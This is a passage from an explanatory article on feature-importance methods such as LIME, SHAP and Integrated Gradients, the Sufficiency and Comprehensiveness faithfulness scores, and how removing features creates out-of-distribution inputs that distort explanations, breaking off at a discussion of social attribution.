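# The out-of-distribution problem in feature-importance explanations, and the search for explanations over in-distribution counterfactuals

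## How removing parts of an input is used to explain a prediction

A feature-importance explanation identifies which parts of an input mattered most to a machine-learning model's prediction. These parts, or features, can be the words of a text, the pixels of an image or the columns of a table. People want such explanations because a neural network computes its output using a very large number of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why it made a prediction. Even an accurate model can rely on irrelevant features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction identified the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important, though they have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned an accidental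 pattern in its training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

A text classifier receives a text $x$ and returns a probability $f(x)_y$ for each class $y$ on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its prediction, $\hat{y}$, and the probability of that class is its confidence. Take this film review of twenty words:

> The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but the acting is wonderful and I loved every single minute.

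Suppose the classifier returns 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". (These probabilities, and all later ones for the same review, are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The 0.90 doesn't show which words mattered. To find out, researchers run the classifier again on a different input, and their methods differ largely in what that input is.

### Four ways of assigning importance

The simplest method is occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, which deletes one word, runs the classifier on what remains, and records how far the probability falls. If deleting "loved" from the review lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, then "loved" has an importance of 0.08. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with sentences from film reviews, measuring the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. Some words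 had negative importance, which means that the classifier gave the correct label a higher probability without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence. Occlusion can underrate words that are redundant, as Zhou and Shah (2022) show in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". If any one of the three adjectives is deleted, the other two still support a positive prediction, so each can look unimportant.

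LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes many words at once. It represents the review as a list of twenty 1s, one per word, and draws a large number of random lists in which some of the 1s have become 0s. Each list $z'$ yields a copy $z$ of the review with the corresponding words missing, and the classifier assigns that copy a probability $f(z)$. LIME then fits a linear model, with one weight per word, to these results by minimising

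$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2 ,$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of nonzero weights keeps the result short enough to read, and the weights that survive are the explanation. The cost is one forward pass (one run of the model on one input) for every copy, and Ribeiro and colleagues give timings for 5,000 copies.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them the basis of a method called SHAP. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the prediction when only the features in the subset $S$ are available. The importance of feature $i$ is its average contribution over all subsets that lack it:

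$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The effect of the averaging is easier to see if eighteen words of the review stay in place and only "loved" and "wonderful" share the credit. Suppose the probability is 0.45 without either word, 0.80 with only "loved", 0.82 with only "wonderful" and 0.90 with both. Adding "loved" raises the probability by 0.35 when "wonderful" is missing and by 0.08 when it is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.215. The same calculation gives 0.235 for "wonderful". The two values add up to the full rise from 0.45 to 0.90, whereas occlusion credited "loved" with only 0.08.

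The twenty words have over a million subsets, so in practice people evaluate only a sample of them. $v(S)$ is also hard to define, because most models cannot accept an input with missing features. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average prediction over the possible values of the missing features, given the present ones. A common shortcut is to draw the missing values as if they were independent of the present ones.

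Integrated Gradients deletes nothing. A neural text model first turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and so it is possible to move smoothly from one input to another. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, draw a straight line from it to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each coordinate) along the way:

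$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In this formula $f$ is the probability of the class under study. The importances add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and 20 to 300 steps along the line usually approximate the integral to within 5%. For text the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text model, but they use it because, they argue, training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Integrated Gradients therefore also depends on the model's behaviour at points other than the original review, and for text most of those points don't correspond to any sentence.

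### Importance compared with what?

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, work by simulating the removal of features. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to examine (such as its prediction or its error), and how to summarise the results as a score per feature or a short list of features. Because these choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could combine them to build and test more than 60 new methods. Integrated Gradients is not among the 26, but it needs a baseline input, which serves much the same purpose as removing features.

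A claim of importance seems to require some such comparison. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation hold that a why-question has the form "Why P rather than Q?", even when the speaker leaves Q unsaid. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise say that to blame a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Covert and colleagues trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

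In the review example, the measured importance of "loved" depends on the unstated Q. Deleting the word lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, a difference of 0.08. Replacing it with "hated" might lower the probability to 0.30, a difference of 0.60. Both can be correct because each compares the review with a different alternative. A survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, makes the general point that every method for dividing a prediction into contributions from features needs a reference point, whether or not its users state it, and that no such method is free of assumptions.

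Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values are computed by changing the numbers from baseline to input one at a time, in both orders, and each number gets half the credit. They concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

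Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *Search Methods for Sufficient, Socially-Aligned Feature Importance Explanations with In-Distribution Counterfactuals*, write the comparison in a notation that makes the alternative explicit. For an input with $d$ features, an explanation $e$ is a list of $d$ 0s and 1s, where 1 marks a feature to keep and 0 a feature to replace. Its sparsity is the share of features it keeps. A method such as LIME gives each word a score, which can be converted to an $e$ by keeping, for example, the two highest-scoring words. For the review, that $e$ has a 1 at positions 14 ("wonderful") and 17 ("loved") and a 0 everywhere else.

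The Replace function is the rule for what stands in for a feature marked 0, and its output, $\text{Replace}(x, e)$, is the counterfactual input. Hase and colleagues compare five such rules for text:

- delete the token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which the model reads text) and close the gap;
- put a special MASK token in its place;
- set its embedding to zero;
- leave the token where it is but block the model's attention to it, so that it cannot affect the representations of the other tokens;
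- fill the gap with likely words from a language model and average the resulting predictions.

The same $e$ therefore gives up to five different counterfactual inputs, and possibly five different answers to the question of what mattered.

### Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

Once there are several explanations of one prediction, someone has to choose between them. The scores in widest use come from a benchmark for language models: DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to medical articles of nearly 5,000. The human markings make it possible to check whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people would point to. They cannot show whether it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model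 reached its prediction, since a model may get the right answer from the wrong words. For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores based on removal. In the notation of Hase and colleagues both have the same form:

$$\text{Suff}(f,x,e) = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat{y}}$$

$$\text{Comp}(f,x,e) = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{Replace}(x,e))_{\hat{y}}$$

Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness differ in which words $e$ keeps. For Sufficiency, $e$ keeps only the most important 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens in turn, and the score is the average of the four results. If those words are enough to support the prediction, confidence hardly falls, so a lower score is better. For Comprehensiveness, $e$ keeps 95, 90, 80 and 50% of the tokens and replaces the important ones. Confidence should then fall sharply, so a higher score is better. The important words have 0s in $e$ when calculating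 Comprehensiveness, which can be confusing.

Here are both scores for the film review, using an explanation that ranks "loved" first and "wonderful" second. The review has twenty words, so the percentages correspond to 1, 2, 4 and 10 words. All the probabilities are invented.

| Important words | P(positive), only these kept | Sufficiency | P(positive), these removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
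| loved | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| loved, wonderful | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| the above, acting, minute | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| the above, but, is, and, I, every, single | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| **Average** | | **−0.015** | | **0.48** |

The Comprehensiveness column shows the effect of redundancy. Removing "loved" alone lowers the predicted probability of a positive review by only 0.08, because "wonderful" is still there, while removing both words lowers it by 0.45. With ten words removed, little remains except the words about the thin plot and the old jokes, and the classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to the review being negative.

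Most of the Sufficiency values are below zero, which means that the classifier is more confident in its prediction on the selected words than on the full text. In this example, that happens because the full review contains complaints that count against "positive", and the explanation leaves them out. This counts as a good score, but a reader shown only "loved" and "wonderful" would not learn that the classifier also had evidence against "positive". A negative value can also occur because the model behaves erratically on text unlike its training data, and the score does not distinguish between these two causes. A negative Comprehensiveness is stranger, since it means that confidence rose when the supposedly decisive words were removed.

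Sufficiency can be negative on real data. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues report an average of −0.154 for LIME, though the classifier was poor at the task. In their film-review results, which are more typical, LIME had a Sufficiency of 0.093 and a Comprehensiveness of 0.187, while a random ordering of the words had 0.330 and 0.058. A random baseline like this is useful because the raw scores depend heavily on the model and the dataset.

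The scores also depend on whether they are computed from probabilities or log-odds. Hase and colleagues compute a second version of each score from log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. In the table, the rise from 0.90 to 0.97 is slightly smaller than the fall from 0.90 to 0.82, but in log-odds the rise is larger, at 1.28 compared with 0.68.

Papers also differ in the percentages of tokens they use and in the sign of Sufficiency, which matters when comparing their figures. DeYoung and colleagues include the top 1% of tokens, which Hase and colleagues drop because 1% and 5% both round up to a single token in a text of up to twenty tokens. Zhou and Shah average over every possible number of words, from none to all of them. Some papers flip Sufficiency so that higher is better. Zhou and Shah do so in their formal definitions but keep the original direction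 in their table of results. Hase and colleagues state in their preprint that lower Sufficiency is better, but mistakenly print an objective that maximises it. Below, lower Sufficiency is better.

### Creating an explanation and scoring one

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP remove features to *create* an explanation, while Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness remove them to *score* an existing explanation, whatever method produced it.

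Removal can be used to build an explanation without being used to score it, and vice versa. DeYoung and colleagues scored explanations built from attention weights, the numbers by which a network sets how much each word contributes to its summary of a text. These weights can be read off without removing any words. The team also scored LIME's rankings by comparing them with the human markings, which requires no removal. On the film reviews, the two kinds of scoring disagreed. Attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), while LIME had the better Comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

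When removal is used both to produce an explanation and to score it, the two Replace functions can differ. For example, LIME usually deletes words, but a researcher could score its explanation by replacing words with MASK tokens. The score would then be based on a different comparison from the one that produced the explanation. Hase and colleagues avoid most of this mismatch by having LIME block attention to the removed words, as their scoring does. For Integrated Gradients, they replace the all-zero baseline with a row of MASK embeddings. A method can also combine the two steps by searching directly for the $e$ with the best score. All of these approaches run the model on altered texts, so if the model behaves unreliably on those texts, errors can enter both when LIME fits its linear model and when its explanation is scored.

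## Why inputs with missing features fall outside the training data

Training teaches a model how to respond to inputs like those in its training set, and removing features usually produces inputs unlike those. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), the later version of the preprint described above, defines an out-of-distribution (OOD) input as one that does not come from the training distribution. For language models, which usually go through a long general pretraining and then a short fine-tuning on a particular task, this means the distribution of the fine-tuning data.

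An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, even if that exact input never occurred in training. Let $p$ be the distribution of film reviews that people write, and suppose someone collected the training set from it. A review that someone writes tomorrow is in-distribution. A copy of it with eighteen words blanked out is out-of-distribution (OOD), because it has a different source, and its probability under $p$ is at or near zero. Nobody knows $p$ exactly for text or images, so in practice researchers treat being OOD as a matter of degree. They estimate how improbable an altered input is under $p$, how far the distribution of altered inputs lies from $p$, or how much worse the model performs.

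### How removal leaves the distribution

Some Replace functions insert a symbol that never appears in the fine-tuning data, such as the MASK token. The language model BERT gained its general knowledge of language by predicting words replaced with MASK tokens. But people normally fine-tune it on complete texts, so it gets no examples of how a MASK token should affect its classification of a film review. Hase and colleagues imagine a BERT model fine-tuned to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the only word always produces the same input, a lone MASK token. Every explanation then compares the model's output for the real word with $f(\text{MASK})$, which the model could not have learned from its fine-tuning data. An embedding of all zeros is even further from the training data, because it doesn't correspond to any token in the vocabulary.

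Deleting words avoids foreign symbols but may leave a sequence that nobody would write. Keeping only the two top-ranked words of the example review leaves "wonderful loved". Other deletions produce more natural text, depending on which words are removed. If only "single" is deleted, the review ends in "every minute" and would pass for an original.

In a table, each value can be ordinary and the combination impossible. Suppose a bank's model uses a customer's age and years of employment, and an explanation method keeps the age, 19, but draws the other figure at random from all customers. Some of the copies will describe a 19-year-old who has worked for thirty years. Sarpong and Commey set out two ways to define the prediction when only the features in $S$ are present:

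$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version, a common shortcut, fills in the missing features $\bar S$ without regard to the others, so it produces unrealistic inputs such as a teenager with long work experience. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, which stays within the data but requires estimating conditional averages, and this is hard with many features. The two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other, which is rare in real data.

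Each of the $d$ features in an input is either kept or replaced, so the input has $2^d$ masked versions. The twenty-word review has 1,048,576, and an ordinary training set contains at most one of them, the complete original. BoolQ passages average about 122 tokens, and a passage of that length has about $5 \times 10^{36}$ masked versions, while the dataset has 9,427 training examples.

The count alone is weak evidence, because the training set also lacks almost every sensible review that anyone could write. The amount of damage to a typical version matters more. Only 1,351 of the 1,048,576 versions of the review are missing three words or fewer. LIME's default settings, which the supplement to the paper by Hase and colleagues describes, make these lightly damaged versions somewhat more common by drawing the number of removed words at random before choosing the words. Even so, only about one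 in seven of LIME's copies of the review would be missing three words or fewer.

### Confident answers to nonsense

OOD inputs would be less of a problem if models made low-confidence predictions on them. But a standard classifier cannot abstain, because its probabilities must add up to 1 for any input. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace et al., 2018) showed that a model can remain confident even when almost nothing is left of the input.

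Most explanation methods look at the important words, but Feng and colleagues used a procedure called input reduction, which deletes the unimportant ones. It computes the importance of every word, removes the least important, and repeats this for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Leaving out each word in turn would require one forward pass per word, so they approximated the importances with a gradient, which needs a single forward and backward pass and, they report, selects the same words. To find the shortest possible inputs, they added a beam search, which follows several candidate deletions at once.

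Feng and colleagues applied this to three tasks, with a different neural network for each. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a passage from a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. In SNLI, it decides whether a first sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

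The inputs shrank to an average of 2.27 words for SQuAD, 2.30 for VQA and 1.50 for SNLI. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" became "did", and the model gave the same correct answer with a confidence of 0.91, up from 0.78. "What color is the flower?" became "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow" with a confidence of 0.82. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

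To test whether the remaining words justified such confidence, the team took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. They also asked workers to choose between each reduced input and one of the same length made by deleting words at random.

| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred reduced to random (%) |
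|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The workers did much worse with the reduced inputs than with the originals, except on neutral SNLI pairs, and they hardly preferred the reduced inputs to inputs with words removed at random. They saw the same paragraph or image as the model, so that context can't justify the model's confidence.

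Input reduction searches for bad cases, so it doesn't show how common they are among the randomly masked texts that LIME uses. It keeps the prediction the same by design, and deleting the least important word at each step favours deletions that keep confidence up. But the design doesn't guarantee that the process can continue until only one or two words remain. If the models had relied on the question's content as people do, their answers would have changed much sooner.

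Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence. Standard training rewards a model for putting nearly all its probability on the right class, and the training data include no nonsense inputs on which high confidence would be penalized. In one of their examples, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" and the accompanying paragraph names the practice grounds of both teams. They first remove "Broncos", which makes the question impossible to answer. Yet the model's confidence in the start and end of its answer changes only from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88, and it stays near those values until the question reads "Where did practice Super?"

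Occlusion would give "Broncos" a low importance in this example. Feng and colleagues argue that the method isn't at fault, because the word did have little effect on the model. They are more worried about importances that change sharply after a small edit. In another example, "advertisement" goes from the most important word to the least important in one step, when a single word that had been rated unimportant is removed. We can learn little about the original sentence from an explanation this unstable.

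One attempted repair was to fine-tune the models to give high-entropy (evenly spread) probabilities on reduced inputs. The average length of the reduced inputs rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA, while accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. This fine-tuning makes a model less confident on nonsensical inputs, but doesn't train it to get the right answer from an incomplete text.

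### Blacked-out regions of images

Pixels can't be deleted from an image the way words can be deleted from a text. A convolutional network, for years the standard design for image recognition, slides small filters across a full rectangle of pixels, so any removed pixels must be replaced, usually with black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

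When a random half of each image was blacked out, the network's predictions fell mostly into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. Scattered black squares look like a crossword puzzle, and the network treated them as part of the picture, although they were meant to represent missing information. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

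Lost information does not explain this well, because the network's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant regions were removed first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class, as measured by distance in WordNet, a database of related concepts.

Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed with each other barely more than random explanations would. The team then blacked out the top-ranked regions and counted how many predictions changed, using four rankings: the network's own LIME explanation, one from a copy trained with another random seed, one from a different architecture, and a random ranking. All four changed predictions at about the same rate. Blacking out almost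 any set of regions had this effect, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

Missing patches affect a vision transformer much less. It cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, so researchers can drop a patch without replacing it. Jain and colleagues tested one, ViT-S, which often kept its original prediction with large parts of the image missing. When its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one (the flatworm became a sea slug). Its own LIME explanation also beat the other three rankings. Its perfect agreement across fill colours is less impressive, since a dropped patch has no colour.

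This comparison changes both the architecture and the Replace function, so it can't show which helps. A later example suggests that the architecture alone isn't enough. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans, then blacked out patches without dropping them. On one scan, masking irrelevant patches changed the prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Familiarity with masked images also matters. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the squares blacked out, its own LIME explanation did better than the other rankings.

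To measure the bias over a whole dataset, Sridhar and colleagues use a definition that goes back to Jain and colleagues. It compares how often the model predicts each class on altered inputs $x'$ and on clean inputs $x$:

$$\text{MissingnessBias}(f) = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\;\Big\|\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If a model labels 50% of the clean scans "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones, its bias is $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$.

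The measure misses changes that cancel out, so a model that switched equal numbers of scans from "tumor" to "healthy" and from "healthy" to "tumor" would score zero. Some of the shift may also be reasonable, because "healthy" is a fair answer when a black patch covers the tumour. To address this, Sridhar and colleagues repeat the test without covering the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, and the skew towards "healthy" persists.

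### Five Replace functions compared

If the filler matters this much for images, it may matter for text as well. Hase and colleagues compared the five Replace functions introduced earlier. For the example review, with only "wonderful" and "loved" kept, they work as follows:

| Replace function | What the model processes | What is unusual about it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | All twenty words, with the attention to eighteen of them set to zero and the rest rescaled to add up to 1 | Two words at positions 14 and 17 with nothing around them |
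| MASK token | Two words and eighteen MASK tokens | A symbol absent from fine-tuning |
| Zero vector | Two words and eighteen all-zero embeddings | Embeddings that belong to no word |
| Slice out | "wonderful loved", at positions 1 and 2 | A text that nobody would write |
| Marginalize | Several texts with a language model's guesses in the gaps, whose predictions it then combines | Guesses that may not fit the review |

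They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa (a version of BERT that Facebook retrained with an improved recipe) on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained ten models with different random seeds. They then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the input tokens at random and measured accuracy, because a model should do worse the further an input lies from its training data. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to instruction-tuned language models.

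Accuracy is an imperfect proxy for how far an input is from the training data, because it also falls when information is removed. No person or model could classify every review from a fifth of its words. Hase and colleagues deal with this by removing the same tokens under every Replace function, so a difference in accuracy between two functions must come mostly from what replaces the missing words. The remaining information still differs slightly, since MASK tokens show where words were removed and slicing them out does not, but this matters little compared with the words themselves. Models fine-tuned on incomplete texts recover up to 22.9 points of accuracy, which is further evidence that lost information doesn't explain the whole drop.

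The proxy has another weakness, which is that accuracy can stay high on altered inputs that are out-of-distribution. Feng and colleagues' procedure cuts questions down to one or two words but stops before the prediction changes. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and a test based on it would wrongly count these questions as in-distribution. Random removal makes such cases less likely but doesn't rule them out.

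The attention mask and the MASK token did best. The table shows the better one's largest lead over the third-best function.

| Model and dataset | Largest lead over the third-best function (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

All four differences are statistically significant, with $p$-values of 0.0008 or less. Some other gaps were much larger. With BERT on SST-2, the zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the MASK token, and marginalization was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best function. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend the attention mask or the MASK token for models that have had only standard training. These models encounter something like both during training, since pretraining uses MASK tokens and attention masks hide the padding that brings short texts up to the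 length of longer ones. That may be why the two methods do well, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The result for marginalization deserves less weight than its size suggests. According to the supplement, the other four functions got ten random masks per text, and the final prediction was the majority vote over the ten masked copies. Marginalization got only one mask because it is more than ten times slower. With 80% of tokens removed, a given token survives in at least one of ten copies with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, so the vote draws on about 89% of the text, compared with 20% for marginalization. Marginalization's guesses may also mislead the classifier, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the lack of a vote.

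### Measuring the distance from the data

A more direct approach is to compare the altered inputs with the original data, without using the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for time series, such as sensor readings, in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. They kept the points that an explanation had selected and replaced the rest with zeros, average values, or background values drawn from the dataset.

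They estimated the probability density of the original series and computed the log-density of each altered one, where a higher value means a more typical series. They also computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the two collections as wholes and is lower when they are more alike. The results for their four synthetic datasets are:

| Dataset | Log-density: zeros | Mean | Background | MMD: zeros | Mean | Background |
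|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | −36.7 | −36.5 | −53.9 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.024 |
| SeqComb-UV | −90.1 | −83.0 | −100.1 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.009 |
| SeqComb-MV | −257.0 | −230.3 | −260.2 | 0.248 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| LowVar | −432.0 | −429.3 | −474.5 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.104 |

Density and MMD rank the fillers in nearly opposite orders. Background values are the worst filler on all four datasets by density but the best on three by MMD. This is probably because values taken from real data have the right overall spread, so the altered series look normal as a collection, but each one has sudden jumps where kept and borrowed points meet. A claim that one filler is "more in-distribution" than another therefore needs to specify the measure. Density seems more relevant to single explanations, because they depend on single altered inputs.

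### How far the disturbance reaches into the model

A filler that replaces missing audio is itself a sound, so it isn't neutral to a classifier. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, tested three audio classifiers on 1,100 clips. When they replaced an entire clip with zeros, one classifier predicted "Silence" with a confidence of 0.61, and another predicted "Music" with a confidence of only 0.19. Random noise led to predictions of "White noise" or "Static", and average values led one classifier to predict "Mains hum".

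They then masked the clips partially, 9,600 times each. A classifier's output here is a list of 527 scores, one per type of sound. Let $d$ be the straight line from the output for the fully replaced clip to the output for the original, and $\Delta v$ the displacement from the fully replaced clip to a partly masked one. The displacement splits into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it:

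$$\tau = \frac{\Delta v \cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \lVert \Delta v - \tau d\rVert .$$

On average, $d_\perp$ made up between 41 and 77% of the total displacement, depending on the model and the filler. It would have been close to zero if restoring pieces of a clip simply moved the output back towards the original. LIME and SHAP track only the score of one class, so they can't capture most of the movement that $d_\perp$ measures.

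These percentages make the sideways movement seem larger than it is. The two parts are the legs of a right triangle, so they don't add up to 100%, and a perpendicular share of 41% leaves about 91% along the line. Even a perfect classifier would show some sideways movement. If a clip contains a dog and a voice, and the mask removes the voice, the output should move towards "dog" alone, which isn't on the line.

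Two of the study's classifiers had the same design and training data, except that one had also trained on clips with strips set to zero. When zeros were the filler, the perpendicular part varied about half as much in that classifier as in the other (7.5 against 14.6). With the other two fillers, the classifiers differed little, so training on incomplete clips helped mainly with the filler used in training.

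In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) asked whether a network that assigns a masked image to the right class does so using the same internal features as for the original image. They created masks by directly optimizing the insertion score, which is the average probability of the predicted class as the top-ranked pixels are restored to a blank image. This score is an image counterpart of Sufficiency in which higher is better. To find the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original image, they switched channels off one at a time until the probability had halved. They then measured the insertion score again with those channels off.

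On two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, switching off the selected channels left 36 to 46% of the score for established explanation methods, but 79 and 82% for the optimized masks. Switching off as many random channels changed almost nothing. With the optimized masks, the networks had therefore reached the right class largely through a different pathway, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. In a separate test that started from an all-black image, the same optimization made convolutional networks predict a requested class for 92.8 to 100% of targets.

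This is strong evidence about optimized masks, but weaker evidence about ordinary ones. Ordinary masks do change a network's activations. For five established methods, the cosine similarity between VGG16's final-layer activations for masked and original images was between 0.26 and 0.64, where 1 would mean the same direction. But hiding part of an image is bound to change the activations, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that they have no threshold beyond which a change makes an explanation wrong.

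Sridhar and colleagues are less concerned about missingness bias and argue that it is often a superficial artifact of the model's output. Without changing the model, they apply a linear correction to its class scores, which has only six parameters when there are two classes. The correction consistently reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and it often matched or beat retraining. This need not conflict with the evidence for rerouting. The correction is meant to restore the class that the model predicted on the complete input, and it can do this without restoring the computation that produced the prediction.

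## Social misalignment: when an explanation carries information people do not expect

The best-known objection to testing explanations on OOD inputs is that the results are ambiguous. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that removing the pixels an explanation ranks highest can make a classifier less accurate for two reasons. The pixels may have held information that the classifier needed, or the classifier may have failed because the altered images look nothing like its training images.

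To find out how much a shift in distribution can lower accuracy, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of the altered images correctly, compared with 76.68% of the complete ones. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on altered images classified 63.53% correctly. Most of the necessary information was therefore still in the images, and the ordinary network's accuracy fell mainly because of the shift in distribution. Hooker and colleagues based a benchmark on this kind of retraining, though *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found a persistent "blurriness bias" in its scores.

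Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity about a single trained model. Replacing the features changed the model's output. The output might have been different if the altered input had been in-distribution, but that would have required different training data, and therefore a different model.

Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset to support their own argument, but it also supports this reply. It has sixteen features, of which four carry information about the label. The other twelve contain only noise, most of it from a source that affects all sixteen. They fitted a linear model and removed the twelve noise features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began to remove the informative features. Hooker and colleagues treat the early fall as a failure of the test, because it makes useless features look important.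 But the fitted model probably did use them. A linear model can use a feature that contains only the shared noise to subtract that noise from the informative features, and removing the feature spoils the subtraction. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise in another way. Fitting a new model therefore shows which features a model of this type needs, while testing without retraining shows which ones this particular model used.

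The reply leaves some ambiguity, because replacing a feature removes one thing and adds another, such as the black squares that ResNet-50 mistook for a crossword puzzle. Hase and colleagues conclude that the case against OOD inputs needs a stronger argument, and they base theirs on what people take an explanation to mean.

### Causal and social attribution

They borrow the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who studied "select-predict" models in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. These are text classifiers that are supposed to explain their own predictions. A selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

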